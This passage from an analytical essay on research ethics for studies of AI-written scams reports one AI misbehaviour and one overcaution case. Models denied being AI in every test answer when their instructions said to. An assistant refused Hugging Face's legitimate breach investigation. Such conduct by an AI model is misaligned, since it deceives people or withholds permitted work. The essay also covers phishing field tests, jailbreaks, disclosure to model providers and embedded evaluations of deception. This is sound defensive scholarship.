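The researchers sent 268 messages and recorded 12 clicks, from 12 different people. That is 11% of the volunteers, though with so few people the true rate could be well above or below this, and 4.5% of the messages. Meta's models wrote the messages behind eight of the clicks:

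| Model that wrote the message | Messages sent | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| GPT | 33 | 0 |

(The messages in this breakdown add up to 269, one more than the stated total.)

These numbers are too small to rank the models. The messages also followed different templates, so a model may have done well because it wrote about a more tempting subject.

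The 12 people whom Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" had only opened a link. They gave away no password and lost no money. Even if 7.9% of clicks led to a payment, the highest rate in the 2024 profit model, 12 clicks would produce slightly less than one victim on average. That rate may be wrong for older people, but the study provides no better one.

The researchers contacted some of the people who had clicked, and several agreed to an interview. One was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently come close to losing money to a real scam before his bank declined the transaction. His account is useful evidence of how narrowly people can avoid such losses, and it also shows that a study like this can reach someone who has just had a bad experience with fraud.

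Heiding and Lermen do not say whether they paid the volunteers or whether they explained the study to the 96 who did not click. They may have done both. If they did not debrief everyone, most participants never found out they had received simulated scams, and some may have reported the messages or worried about them. Heiding and Lermen write that volunteers gained practical knowledge of security threats, and several volunteers told them they appreciated the lesson. But the paper describes a lesson only for people who clicked, which is a weak basis for a claim about the whole group.

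### Whether to test the people whom fraud hurts most

There is a good case for including older people. Heiding and colleagues recruited around universities in 2024, and participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues were 37 on average. Security advisers cannot safely assume that the messages that fool these participants would also be the ones that fool a retired person living alone. Excluding older people would spare them the test, but others would then have to guess how to protect them.

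Age alone is also a poor reason to treat someone as unable to decide. OHRP's guidance calls for extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to pressure. Its examples, which are not meant to be complete, include children, prisoners and people with little money or education, but not older people. Abadie and colleagues object to review boards that make condescending assumptions about what vulnerable people can handle, and a retired physician could reasonably object to the same assumptions about older people.

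However, the test itself may hurt older people more. An 85-year-old who clicks on a fake link may take it as a sign that they can no longer manage their own affairs, or fear that their children will think so, whereas a 30-year-old would probably just be embarrassed. Researchers have not measured how often older people react this way. Those who do are unlikely to volunteer for an interview, so the thanks that Heiding and Lermen received don't show that such reactions are rare.

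Confidentiality also matters more, because a list of older people who open scam links would be valuable to a fraudster. In a small club, other members might recognise a participant from their age and former profession. Researchers should get permission from each participant who clicked before giving their name to a journalist who wants to interview them about it.

A study that takes these risks should answer a question that requires older participants, but this one answered very little. It had no younger group, so it cannot show that older people are easier to fool. It also had no human-written messages, so it cannot show that AI has made their situation worse. It shows only that some older volunteers opened links in AI-written e-mails, which few people would have doubted. The other half of the paper, on whether models will write such scams, did not need volunteers.

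A better study would send the same messages to older and younger adults and tell both groups in advance that the description was incomplete. SACHRP suggests giving people time to discuss a study with someone they trust and asking them to explain it back in their own words, and both steps would suit the older adults. The researchers could ask about recent losses to fraud among other questions about health and stress, so that the question would not reveal the study's purpose. With about a hundred older volunteers, they could also debrief each one in person, as Resnik and Finn recommend.

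### The people who write the scams or play the scammer

Someone also has to deceive the participants. In Braunschweig, a single researcher spent up to seven minutes on each of 100 employees, or almost 12 hours at most, reading about real people and working out how to fool them. If students do this work for course credit, it would be sensible to offer them another task that takes similar time and effort, as OHRP's advice on students in research suggests.

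The human partners in the study by Gressel and colleagues had a harder task. For a week, they used an invented identity and followed a scam playbook while talking to people who believed the friendship was real. This was part of their regular work, so they received wages for it but may have found it difficult to refuse.

The human partners were staff, but they also seem to meet the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, because the study measured how much trust they won and how many people did as they asked. It published these results beside those of an AI that did better. If they were subjects, they should have had the chance to consent or decline like anyone else, with an assurance that their employer would not use their results to judge them. Even if a review board decided they were not subjects, they should still have been offered other work if they did not want to deceive people,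 and a debriefing of their own at the end.

Gressel and colleagues planned more support for the team that interviewed people from scam operations. Researchers had regular check-ins and access to the university's mental health services, and anyone could step back from the work without penalty. The same terms would suit people who write scams or pose as scammers, and the assistants who check other people's private chats twice a day for signs of distress.

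Many of those interviewed were trafficking survivors who had written real scams under threat. The researchers reached them through aid organisations, survivor networks and other contacts, spoke only to people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to be interviewed, and recorded no audio or video. Anonymity is especially important for these survivors because a recognisable account could expose them to the syndicate or to prosecution. Gressel and colleagues want governments to treat them as victims and grant them legal immunity. Abadie and colleagues write that payment is often appropriate for highly vulnerable participants, and sometimes a duty. Survivors who explain how a scam compound works have at least as good a claim to payment as people who rate e-mails in a survey.

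## Reporting findings to model providers and e-mail vendors

A study of AI-written scams often reveals problems that a company could act on. A model may have written messages that its safeguards should have stopped, or a spam filter may have let them through. Computer security researchers report such problems to the company responsible through a standard process called coordinated disclosure.

A person who finds a software flaw begins by telling the maker in private, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maker then has a set period, often about 90 days, to write and distribute a fix. After that, the finder publishes the flaw, whether or not the fix is ready. The private notice keeps attackers from learning of the flaw while users are still exposed, and the deadline gives the maker a reason not to ignore the report.

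### The USENIX rule

USENIX made disclosure part of the ethics review for its 2026 security conference. According to its guidelines, publishing a vulnerability before the responsible company knows about it can expose people to harm, and so can keeping quiet, because an attacker may find the flaw independently. Authors must disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, or give clear and convincing arguments that another timeline is better for users or the public. The conference may reject a paper if its authors tell nobody before submitting and cannot justify the delay.

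Authors must also state whom they told and what happened as a result. If a flaw is widespread or many organisations would have to act, USENIX suggests reporting it through a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Authors could also give companies more time by asking the conference to hold back an accepted paper until its opening day, 12 August 2026. Final versions from the first round of submissions were due on 15 January, so an embargo could add almost seven months. It would achieve little if the authors had already posted a preprint, which the conference allows.

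The rule does not specify whether a model that will write a scam has a vulnerability. But a paper that reports a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, seems to fall under the rule, because the conference lists jailbreaks among the attacks on machine learning that it wants papers about. It is much less clear that there is anything to disclose when a model writes a persuasive e-mail in response to an ordinary request.

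### Why there is no single patch

A software flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code, and the attack stops working once the maker corrects that code. A model's behaviour, however, comes from its training as a whole and varies by chance. Reuters (2025) tested six chatbots on scams aimed at older people and found that the same request could produce a refusal in one session and a scam a few minutes later.

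This variation makes a partial fix less valuable than it looks. If a model complies with a request with probability p, the chance of getting at least one scam in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a provider retrains its model to comply with one scam request in ten instead of one in two, ten attempts would still produce at least one scam 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so the improvement delays a patient scammer by only a few minutes. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody is monitoring them. A provider that notices ten such requests and closes the account may therefore do more good than one that only improves the refusals.

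Researchers also can't easily confirm that a fix has worked. If they repeat a request 100 times after the retraining and get 100 refusals, the true rate of compliance could still be about 3%. A report to a provider should therefore include the number of attempts, how often the model complied, the model version and the date, not just one example of a scam.

No filter can identify every scam from the text alone because, as Heiding and Lermen point out, malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. An invitation to a charity event is fraudulent only if the charity does not exist, and a model that refused to write such invitations would be useless to real charities.

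Providers have commercial reasons not to refuse too many requests. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that companies have to balance over-enforcement against under-enforcement to keep their products competitive. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. Many customers want a model that writes persuasive e-mails without asking questions, whereas no customer wants a bug that leaks passwords. A provider may therefore understand a report and still decide not to change the model.

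If anyone can download a model, reporting a finding to its provider can only influence the next version. The Braunschweig researchers ran open models on their own hardware, so no provider could have changed those copies or monitored their use.

### Other companies that could act

A scam message passes through several companies' systems, and the model provider is often not the one best placed to stop it.

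| Who could act | What they could change | What researchers could usefully report |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, filters and account monitoring | How often the model complied, and any signs of criminal use |
| E-mail service | Spam filters, warnings and checks on senders | Which kinds of message reached the inbox |
| Impersonated organisation | Warnings to customers and authentication of its own mail | How the messages used its name |
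| Domain registrar | Identity checks on buyers | How easily the researchers registered a misleading address |

E-mail services have the most to learn from field tests. The Braunschweig spam filter, for example, caught almost none of the personalised messages, a finding that would interest the filter's maker more than the model's. But sending the filter's maker the messages that got through would help only a little. Heiding and Lermen explain that traditional filters compare incoming mail with a database of known malicious patterns, while a model can write a new message for every recipient.

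They therefore prefer defences that do not depend on the wording, such as cryptographic proof that a message comes from its claimed sender, or a law requiring people to verify their identity before they can buy a domain name. No single company could put either in place within 90 days of a private notice, because many e-mail services would have to adopt sender authentication and a legislature would have to pass the identity law.

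Some findings about e-mail do fit the ordinary reporting procedure. Heiding and Lermen cite a case in which hidden text in an e-mail triggered false security warnings in Gmail. The flaw was in one company's product and had no legitimate use.

Impersonated organisations get less attention, although they can warn the people a scam targets. In tests by Reuters, chatbots wrote false messages in the names of the US tax authority (the IRS) and large banks. The IRS declined to comment. A JPMorgan Chase spokesperson said that the bank was investing billions in protecting customers and that technology companies needed to make similar commitments. A bank that receives a report can tell its customers what to look out for, but it has no control over the model that wrote the message.

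### The notice to four providers in August 2025

Gressel and colleagues give the fullest account of a notice in this field. In August 2025, they told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about their findings on romance baiting. The notice made four points:

- Crime syndicates use commercial models to support scam conversations.
- Safeguards miss the first contact and the trust-building that follows, because emotional support is not malicious in itself.
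- Models will deny being an AI if their instructions tell them to.
- Existing content filters cannot detect romance-baiting conversations.

The researchers recommended that providers monitor for patterns typical of scams. They also recommended challenge-response techniques, in which a user gives a suspicious chat partner a task that people do better than models, such as certain kinds of counting. These tests may stop working as models improve. The paper does not report a reply from any of the four companies, or any change to their products.

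The four points call for different responses, which may be one reason the result is hard to trace. The first is information about a crime, which a provider can act on by finding and closing accounts. The interviews contained useful leads. Of the 34 insiders interviewed about AI, 30 said workers reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. These interviews began in late 2024, so the researchers could perhaps have passed on some of these leads months before August.

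Of the findings, the models' denial of being an AI is the closest to an ordinary flaw. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five questions, 20 times each, and no model identified itself as an AI in any of the 300 answers. A provider could train a model to answer truthfully whenever someone sincerely asks whether it is an AI. The model would have to distinguish sincere questions from those asked during a game or while writing fiction, when the user may want it to stay in character.

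Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on synthetic conversations, with 250 of each kind. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams, but only 2% of romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations (18.8%), but inspection showed that every flag was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment.

The filters from OpenAI and Google also missed all the tax and e-commerce scams, because the companies had designed them mainly to catch toxic language. The two companies could usefully learn from the notice that they lacked a tool for detecting fraud, but this was not a defect in their existing filters. Nobody could set them a sensible deadline for a fix, because they would first have to build the tool.

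Gressel and colleagues propose software that checks whole conversations for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. But they also expect syndicates to keep using people for the final stage, when the money comes up. A model provider might then see only weeks of friendly chat, while the victim's bank would see only the payments. It would have been sensible to notify banks and messaging services too.

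### When the weakness is already known

Other researchers do not notify anyone. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) did not tell providers about safeguard failures in three current models before publishing *ADVERSA*, reasoning that the study had identified no new technical vulnerability.

That is a good reason not to delay publication, since waiting 90 days protects nobody if attackers already know the technique. It is a weaker reason for not telling the provider at all, because an e-mail takes little time and publication can go ahead the same day. A technique may be widely known even though nobody outside the provider has checked whether it works on the latest model. Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts because they might help attackers, but prompts specific enough to do that would also have helped the provider.

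The best test of whether notifying providers does any good is the 2025 investigation by Reuters, which worked with Heiding on the study of unpaid older volunteers. Heiding and Lermen's paper does not mention notifying providers, but Reuters asked the companies for comment. By then, it was publicly known that chatbots could write phishing e-mails.

| Company | Response to Reuters |
|---|---|
| Google | Said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards, but gave no details |
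| Anthropic | Said phishing violates its usage policy and that it may suspend or end a user's access |
| Meta | Said it invests in safeguards and continues to stress-test its models |
| OpenAI | Declined to comment on the test results, but said it works to disrupt scammers' use of ChatGPT |
| xAI | Did not respond |
| DeepSeek | Did not respond |

A company may act on a report even when the weakness is not new, as Google did when it retrained Gemini. Gemini was not part of the volunteer study, so Google was responding to a separate test in which the chatbot had written a scam e-mail and advised on when to send it. Google did not describe the retraining and Reuters published no repeat test, so it is unclear how much the retraining achieved.

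OpenAI's record gives more support to researchers who see no point in reporting a known weakness. In March 2023, OpenAI stated in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model was useful for drafting phishing e-mails and that it had trained its models to refuse malicious requests. More than two years later, reporters had little trouble getting GPT-5 to write phishing e-mails aimed at older people. The company would have learned nothing from one more notice that ChatGPT can write such e-mails, though a report of how often GPT-5 still wrote them after first refusing might have been more useful.

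Anthropic's answer addressed users rather than the model. The company told Reuters that it had caught and banned people who were using Claude for phishing. Closing scammers' accounts is a real defence, but researchers who report a scam that they had Claude write are also admitting to something the company's usage policy forbids, so they may hesitate to report it.

The companies also faced little legal pressure. According to Reuters, American laws on AI-assisted fraud mostly target the fraudsters, and the companies whose models they use are not liable. Heiding and Lermen want governments to consider requiring providers to monitor and disrupt such misuse, with civil liability for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Providers would then have a strong reason to read the warnings they receive, because an ignored warning could be used as evidence against them.

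### Reporting channels and bug bounties

Google replied to a major news agency that was about to publish. An academic who writes to a general address has less leverage and may not know which team to contact. A finding about scam e-mails could concern the security team, which handles stolen data and broken access controls; the abuse team, which closes accounts; and the people who train the model, who may belong to neither.

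Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have not always covered this kind of finding. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded the content of model responses, explaining that such safety problems are not discrete bugs that can be directly fixed, and sent researchers to a feedback form instead. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many topics, in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. One persuasive e-mail would not have qualified under either scheme. Companies often revise these rules, so researchers need to check the current scope before relying on a bounty.

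The exclusion is understandable. A company that paid for every bad response would receive thousands of them, since anyone can repeat a request until the model complies. A bounty for compliance rates would make more sense. The provider could publish a list of requests that its model should refuse, and pay researchers who show that it complies more often than a stated limit over a set number of attempts.

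In 2025, AI and security researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a shared system for reporting AI flaws. They wanted a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and protect researchers who act in good faith, and better infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects. Such infrastructure would especially help with scams, because the same request often works on several companies' models. Gressel and colleagues had to choose which companies to contact, and the four they wrote to did not include xAI, DeepSeek or any smaller provider.

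A shared reporting system would leave a record of what each company knew. Companies could still do nothing about a report, because the system would not settle whether a persuasive e-mail counts as a flaw. It would also gather many working attacks in one place, so whoever ran it would have to guard the collection and decide which providers to trust with it.

### Testing by agreement with the provider

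Some evaluators avoid the problem of notifying the provider by working with it from the start. The company gives them access to its models, sometimes before release, and they report findings as they go. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such arrangements going back to GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed risks including deception by the model and offensive cybersecurity. In return for access, the company usually gets some control over what the evaluators publish.

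Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and said that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

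A developer's right to redact can remove much of the evidence behind a report's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

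Readers therefore knew that something was missing, but they still could not check the conclusions. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), replying on behalf of Anthropic, refused to give it the full report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Other researchers are unlikely to see evidence that Anthropic withheld from a parliamentary committee.

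A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo's team of six could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its four months of work, a right Apollo regards as essential.

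OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the promise.

These agreements were not written for research on scams. Apollo's team is investigating whether models subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. That is closer to social engineering, but it assesses the company's tests, not how many people a scammer could fool.

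The terms would still be a useful starting point for a team testing an unreleased model's ability to write scams. Anthropic's two reasons for keeping information from the public are that it could be useful to malicious actors or that it is commercially sensitive. The first is a good reason to redact working scam messages. The second is more troubling in this field, because a company might consider its model's compliance rate commercially sensitive, and that rate is one of the results the public most needs. Before they start, researchers should agree with the company that it cannot redact such rates and that any delay will have a fixed limit.

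Researchers who test a public model can give the provider a chance to respond without giving it control over publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators sent a draft to the participating companies one week before publication. They told the companies that they were not asking for approval, and made minor corrections in response to comments. The companies could also redact non-public information, but a team that uses only public access has no reason to offer that. Such a team could send a similar draft to the model provider, the e-mail service and any organisation named in the messages.

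## What to publish and what to withhold

Once a team has told the companies that could act on its findings, it has to decide what to publish. A study of AI-written scams produces several kinds of material, some of which would help a scammer far more than others.

| Material | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | What replication loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results, such as click rates | A sense of which threats to prepare for | A hint about which approach pays | Nearly everything, because no claim is left to check |
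| Example messages | Material for training staff and testing filters | A template, though a model can write another in seconds | A way to judge whether the comparison was fair |
| Prompts | A test that a provider can run on its next model | Wording that already works | The means to produce comparable messages |
| The automated tool | Realistic drills, and repeat tests on new models | Research, writing and sending with little effort | An exact repeat of the procedure |
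| Participants' profiles | Very little | Real targets, with facts about each | A check on how accurate the AI's research was |
| Logs of individual responses | Evidence of which messages need attention | With names, a list of people who click; without them, a record of what persuades | A check on the statistics |

Detailed results and example messages are more useful to other researchers than they may seem. Readers can tell that Czybik and colleagues' headline figure overstated the effect of personalisation only because they published separate click counts. Heiding and colleagues printed their ordinary scam message, and without it nobody could see that the workshop date it gave had passed.

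Profiles are the easiest material to withhold, and a team can show what its search tool finds without exposing a participant. Heiding and colleagues printed a shortened profile of one author, with names removed, and their example of an AI-written message was also addressed to an author.

### The older quarrel over disclosure

Security researchers argued about publication long before language models existed. Happe and colleagues describe a dispute between supporters of full disclosure, who published flaws and attack tools openly to force defenders to act, and software makers, who wanted private notice first. Researchers also disagreed about tools for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems. These tools work equally well for criminals, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, made them accessible to many more people.

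Governments also tried to restrict such tools. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Researchers and companies objected that this would make it harder to routinely share information about software flaws across borders, and the United States declined to apply the rule as first written.

Much of the old case for openness applies to scam research. Criminals already use language models, as Gressel and colleagues point out in defending their decision to publish. Releasing a program without its source code may protect little, because models can now turn a compiled program back into readable code. And if researchers tell governments that AI deceives people as well as experts do, someone outside the team should be able to check the claim.

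Restrictions can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Happe and colleagues, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model refused because of its safeguards, so the company used an open model. Similarly, a small firm could struggle to test its own staff if only approved researchers can use a phishing tool.

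The case for restraint is that people can do more harm with a ready-to-run attack than with the knowledge that it works. Nobody can recall a tool once people have copied it, and a tool built around a language model can improve without any work by its author, because users can plug in a newer model. Cochise, a hacking agent built by two members of the Happe team, performed 16 to 25 times better with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. The phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues built already accepts models from four companies. Researchers who build hacking agents often say that their prototypes are too weak for real attacks, but even if that is true at publication, it may not be a year later.

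The argument for full disclosure is also weaker for scams than for software, because no company can release a patch that stops people from believing a well-written e-mail. Publishing a scam tool might push model providers to monitor their users more closely, but publishing how often their models complied with requests to write scams would probably push them almost as hard.

Happe and colleagues suggest that authors should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defenders. The principle is sensible, but to apply it, authors have to estimate how much work the tool would save an attacker.

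### How much work a released tool would save

Heiding and colleagues provide most of the figures for such an estimate. They did the tool's work by hand for four targets, averaging 23 minutes 27 seconds of research and 10 minutes 10 seconds of writing per target, or about 34 minutes. The tool did the same work for about four cents. They estimate that building it took 260 hours, or five hours a week for a year.

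For 1,000 targets, 34 minutes each comes to 560 hours, and it is tempting to say that releasing the tool would save an attacker that much. But this assumes that the attacker would otherwise write every message by hand. An attacker who can program would build a tool as soon as that became less work. The hours saved by a release are therefore

min(N × h, B) − S

where N is the number of targets, h is the time per target by hand (0.56 hours), B is the time needed to build a similar tool and S is the time needed to get the released one working. The "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in parentheses. The table assumes ten hours for S, which is a guess, and compares the 260 hours from 2024 with an illustrative build time of 20 hours.

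| Targets | Work by hand | Saved if building takes 260 hours | Saved if building takes 20 hours | Saved if the attacker cannot build a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 hours | 46 hours | 10 hours | 46 hours |
| 1,000 | 560 hours | 250 hours | 10 hours | 550 hours |
| 10,000 | 5,600 hours | 250 hours | 10 hours | 5,590 hours |

The answer depends on what we assume the attacker would do without the release. If building the automated tool takes 260 hours, it becomes less work than writing by hand at 464 targets, and beyond that point the time per message no longer matters. Heiding and colleagues' profit model assumes 30 minutes per message by hand and one minute with automated AI, which only moves the threshold to 538 targets.

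The build time matters much more, and the 260-hour figure is probably out of date. It is a rough estimate from 2024 work by people who were also designing an experiment. Happe and colleagues describe how people without training now have models write attack tools for them. If the true figure is closer to 20 hours, a release saves a capable attacker ten hours, worth $620 at the engineer's wage of $62 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use. If it is 260 hours, a release saves 250 hours, worth $15,500.

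The break-even threshold is higher when calculated in money than in hours, because scam writers earn less than engineers. At the average Russian wage in the same paper, $5.47 an hour, preparing one message by hand costs about $3. A gang paying that wage would need roughly 5,300 targets to recover the cost of a tool that took $16,120 to build. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied might save very little even if the tool were free, since insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than access to the models.

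These figures are for a single attacker. The total criminal labour a tool saves also depends on how many scammers download it, which nobody can reliably predict. A tool that saved 1,000 people ten hours each would save four times as much labour as one that saved ten people 250 hours each.

Better models both strengthen and weaken the case for withholding code. They make a released tool more dangerous, because users can plug them into it, but they also make the tool less necessary to scammers, who can ask a model to write a new one. A coding model cannot supply a record of which messages real people believed. Detailed logs and well-tested prompts may therefore stay valuable to an attacker for longer than the software, so a team that withholds its code should think just as carefully about whether to release them.

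### What five teams decided

| Study | Published or promised | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Example messages, an author's shortened profile, the prompts used to detect phishing | The final prompt for writing messages |
| Gressel and colleagues | Synthetic conversations, the code that generated them, the code for testing filters | Agent code, system prompts, interview transcripts, the scam playbook |
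| Francia and colleagues, e-mail survey | The prompt with placeholders, altered example messages, analysis code, de-identified ratings | Original messages, written comments, demographics, workplace details |
| Francia and colleagues, text-message study | De-identified outcomes, analysis code, a prompt with placeholders | Personalised messages, interview material, participants' records |
| Heiding and Lermen | One prompt and the message it produced; code and datasets planned | Nothing stated |

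For security reasons, Heiding and colleagues withheld their final prompt, which was more than 2,000 characters long. But they explain in one sentence of the paper how they avoided most models' refusals, and a scammer could use that advice without the prompt. They do not say whether they would release the tool itself.

Gressel and colleagues said they withheld their agent because its code and prompts would materially help people deceive others, and because they had promised to protect the people they studied. In their ethics statement, they offer the agent's code to verified researchers under appropriate ethical review, but do not explain how they would verify anyone. Their open-science statement lists the code as withheld, without mentioning this offer.

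The team published the 1,000 synthetic conversations from its test of content filters, which it had created because it could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies. Anyone can now repeat that test, which is the part of the study that providers most need to check. The case for releasing the code that generated the conversations is less clear, because its instructions drew on tactics from a scam playbook. Some of what the team withheld in one form may therefore be public in another.

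Synthetic conversations also have a scientific weakness. GPT-4.1 wrote them, so a filter trained on them might learn to recognise GPT-4.1's style instead of a scam. The text-message study by Francia and colleagues suggests this risk is real. Their classifier distinguished GPT-4's messages from students' messages with a balanced accuracy of 88.7%, even after the researchers had standardised links, emojis, punctuation and length. Three experts reviewed 40% of the conversations from Gressel and colleagues for realism, but a realistic conversation can still have the style of the model that wrote it.

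In their e-mail survey, Francia and colleagues say that they do not release ready-to-use prompts, but the prompt they printed lacks only the recipient's details. The placeholders for these details protect the participants but do little to protect anyone else, because a scammer with a target in mind would already have that person's details. Printing the prompt was still reasonable, since its instructions are simple and it shows readers that the researchers left the model to choose the sender and the style of persuasion.

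The researchers promised to release their code and most of their survey data in a repository on publication. They withheld the written comments for privacy and plan to delete the restricted records by 31 May 2028, which will make the comments harder to check. They measured agreement between coders on only 103 responses, so an outside check of the rest would be useful.

In their text-message study, Francia and colleagues are stricter. They will not share the personalised messages even on request, partly because they have not confirmed any outside process for controlled access. Aston University's Forensic Linguistic Databank provides restricted access to one such collection, *Romance Fraud Messages* (2022), which contains messages from three romance scams, up to the first request for money. A similar archive could hold messages from consenting participants, if the consent form covered it.

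The text-message study is hard to repeat partly because of secrecy, but also because the researchers did not record the exact version of GPT-4 or keep complete logs. Without these, even they could not recreate the original run. Recording the model version, date and settings makes a study easier to check and gives an attacker almost no help.

Heiding and Lermen took the most open approach. They printed a prompt that stated its criminal purpose, along with the scam that Meta's model wrote in response. Without the prompt, readers would have to take the researchers' word that the model complied with an openly harmful request. The request was also so ordinary that printing it gave scammers little help.

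Releasing the full set of prompts and responses would have larger benefits and larger risks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each of 240 responses complied with the prompt, including those from Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders need the responses to check those judgements. But some of the 40 prompts were deliberate attempts to get past safeguards, and it would be reasonable for the team to share those only with providers and vetted researchers. No public repository is easy to find, so it is unclear whether the planned release has happened.

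### When a conference asks for the materials

Withholding material now conflicts with the rules of a leading security conference. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires authors to submit their artifacts, meaning the datasets, scripts and programs behind a paper, along with the paper itself, and reviewers use them to judge the work. Each paper must include an open-science appendix that lists everything needed to evaluate its claims. The conference rejects papers that lack this appendix without reviewing them.

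USENIX lets authors leave something out if they explain why. Its examples are licensing restrictions, harm involving study participants, and attack methods that people could misuse before defences are in place. The last example fits software better than scams, because no patch will make it safe to release an agent that wins people's trust. A temporary exception could therefore become permanent.

If authors share an artifact at submission, USENIX also requires it to stay publicly available as a condition of accepting the paper. Read literally, this rules out the compromise of showing reviewers an agent in confidence and then withholding it from the public, even though reviewers must keep the submission itself confidential. The conference could fix this by allowing confidential inspection of dangerous artifacts.

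The exception works in practice, because the conference accepted the paper by Gressel and colleagues with the agent's code withheld. If the authors followed the rule literally, the reviewers assessed the week of conversations without seeing the software that conducted half of them. USENIX invites replication papers, but another team would have to build its own agent to repeat the experiment. If that team got a different result, it could not tell whether the participants or the software caused the difference.

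Happe and colleagues recommend putting the attacking parts of such research behind structured access, where people can use a system through a controlled interface but don't get a copy. A second team could send descriptions of invented targets to the original researchers, who would run the agent and return its messages. That would let outsiders test the agent's writing, though not how it affects people over a week. Happe and colleagues also advise testing a tool with at least two models, which shows how much of the result comes from the tool and how much from the model. Researchers can do this even if they release nothing.

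Structured access requires someone to check requests, keep the system running and watch for misuse, even after the grant has ended and the students have left. It also lets whoever controls access decide who can test the findings. Authors in that position could turn away the people most likely to find a mistake, so a university archive or another outside body should handle the requests where possible.

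## Who reviews the work

Researchers are the first to decide whether a study is acceptable, but they also want to run it, so someone else should check their decision. Several bodies can do this, at different times and with different powers.

| Who judges | When | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | Throughout | Everything | Everything |
| Funder | Before paying | The proposal | The money |
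| IRB | Before recruitment, and before changes to an approved plan | The plan, consent form and any sample messages | The part of the study that involves people |
| Company review board | When the company consults it | Internal plans and unreleased models | Whatever the company lets it stop |
| Conference committee | After the study is finished | The paper and the authors' answers to questions | Publication at that conference |

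No outside reviewer assesses the whole study. An IRB can protect participants before the researchers send any messages, but under American rules it should not count later misuse as a risk. A conference committee can consider that misuse, but by then participants have received the messages and the paper may already be available as a preprint.

Funders are involved earliest and could fill part of the gap. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers outside the US may be free to skip ethics review unless their funding requires it. Under the Common Rule, a US federal department can also suspend or end its support if an institution seriously breaks the rules. But a funder usually reads a proposal written before the team has chosen a model or drafted a message, so it is better placed to require a review than to carry one out.

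### What the main security conferences require

Four conferences dominate computer security research: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied ethics review at all four, using 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 researchers, half of them senior. USENIX was the first of the four to mention ethics in its call, with a single sentence in 2013. By 2026, all four had rules:

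| Conference | Papers that need an ethics section | Position on IRB approval | Who examines concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | All | Not sufficient | Research ethics committee |
| IEEE S&P | All, though the section may just say "None" | Authors disclose an approval or waiver where applicable | Research ethics committee |
| ACM CCS | Those with potential ethical concerns | Neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient | Chairs of each subject track |
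| NDSS | Some, depending on the research | Authors disclose it in some cases | Research ethics committee |

The NDSS row draws on Happe and Cito (2026), whose *Recognition Without Mitigation* compares the rules of six security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics, but two of the smaller ones give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. Happe and Cito report that only USENIX's rules address dual use directly, and ACM CCS has adopted the USENIX policy. Outside security, FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, also warns authors that IRB approval may not settle every ethical concern.

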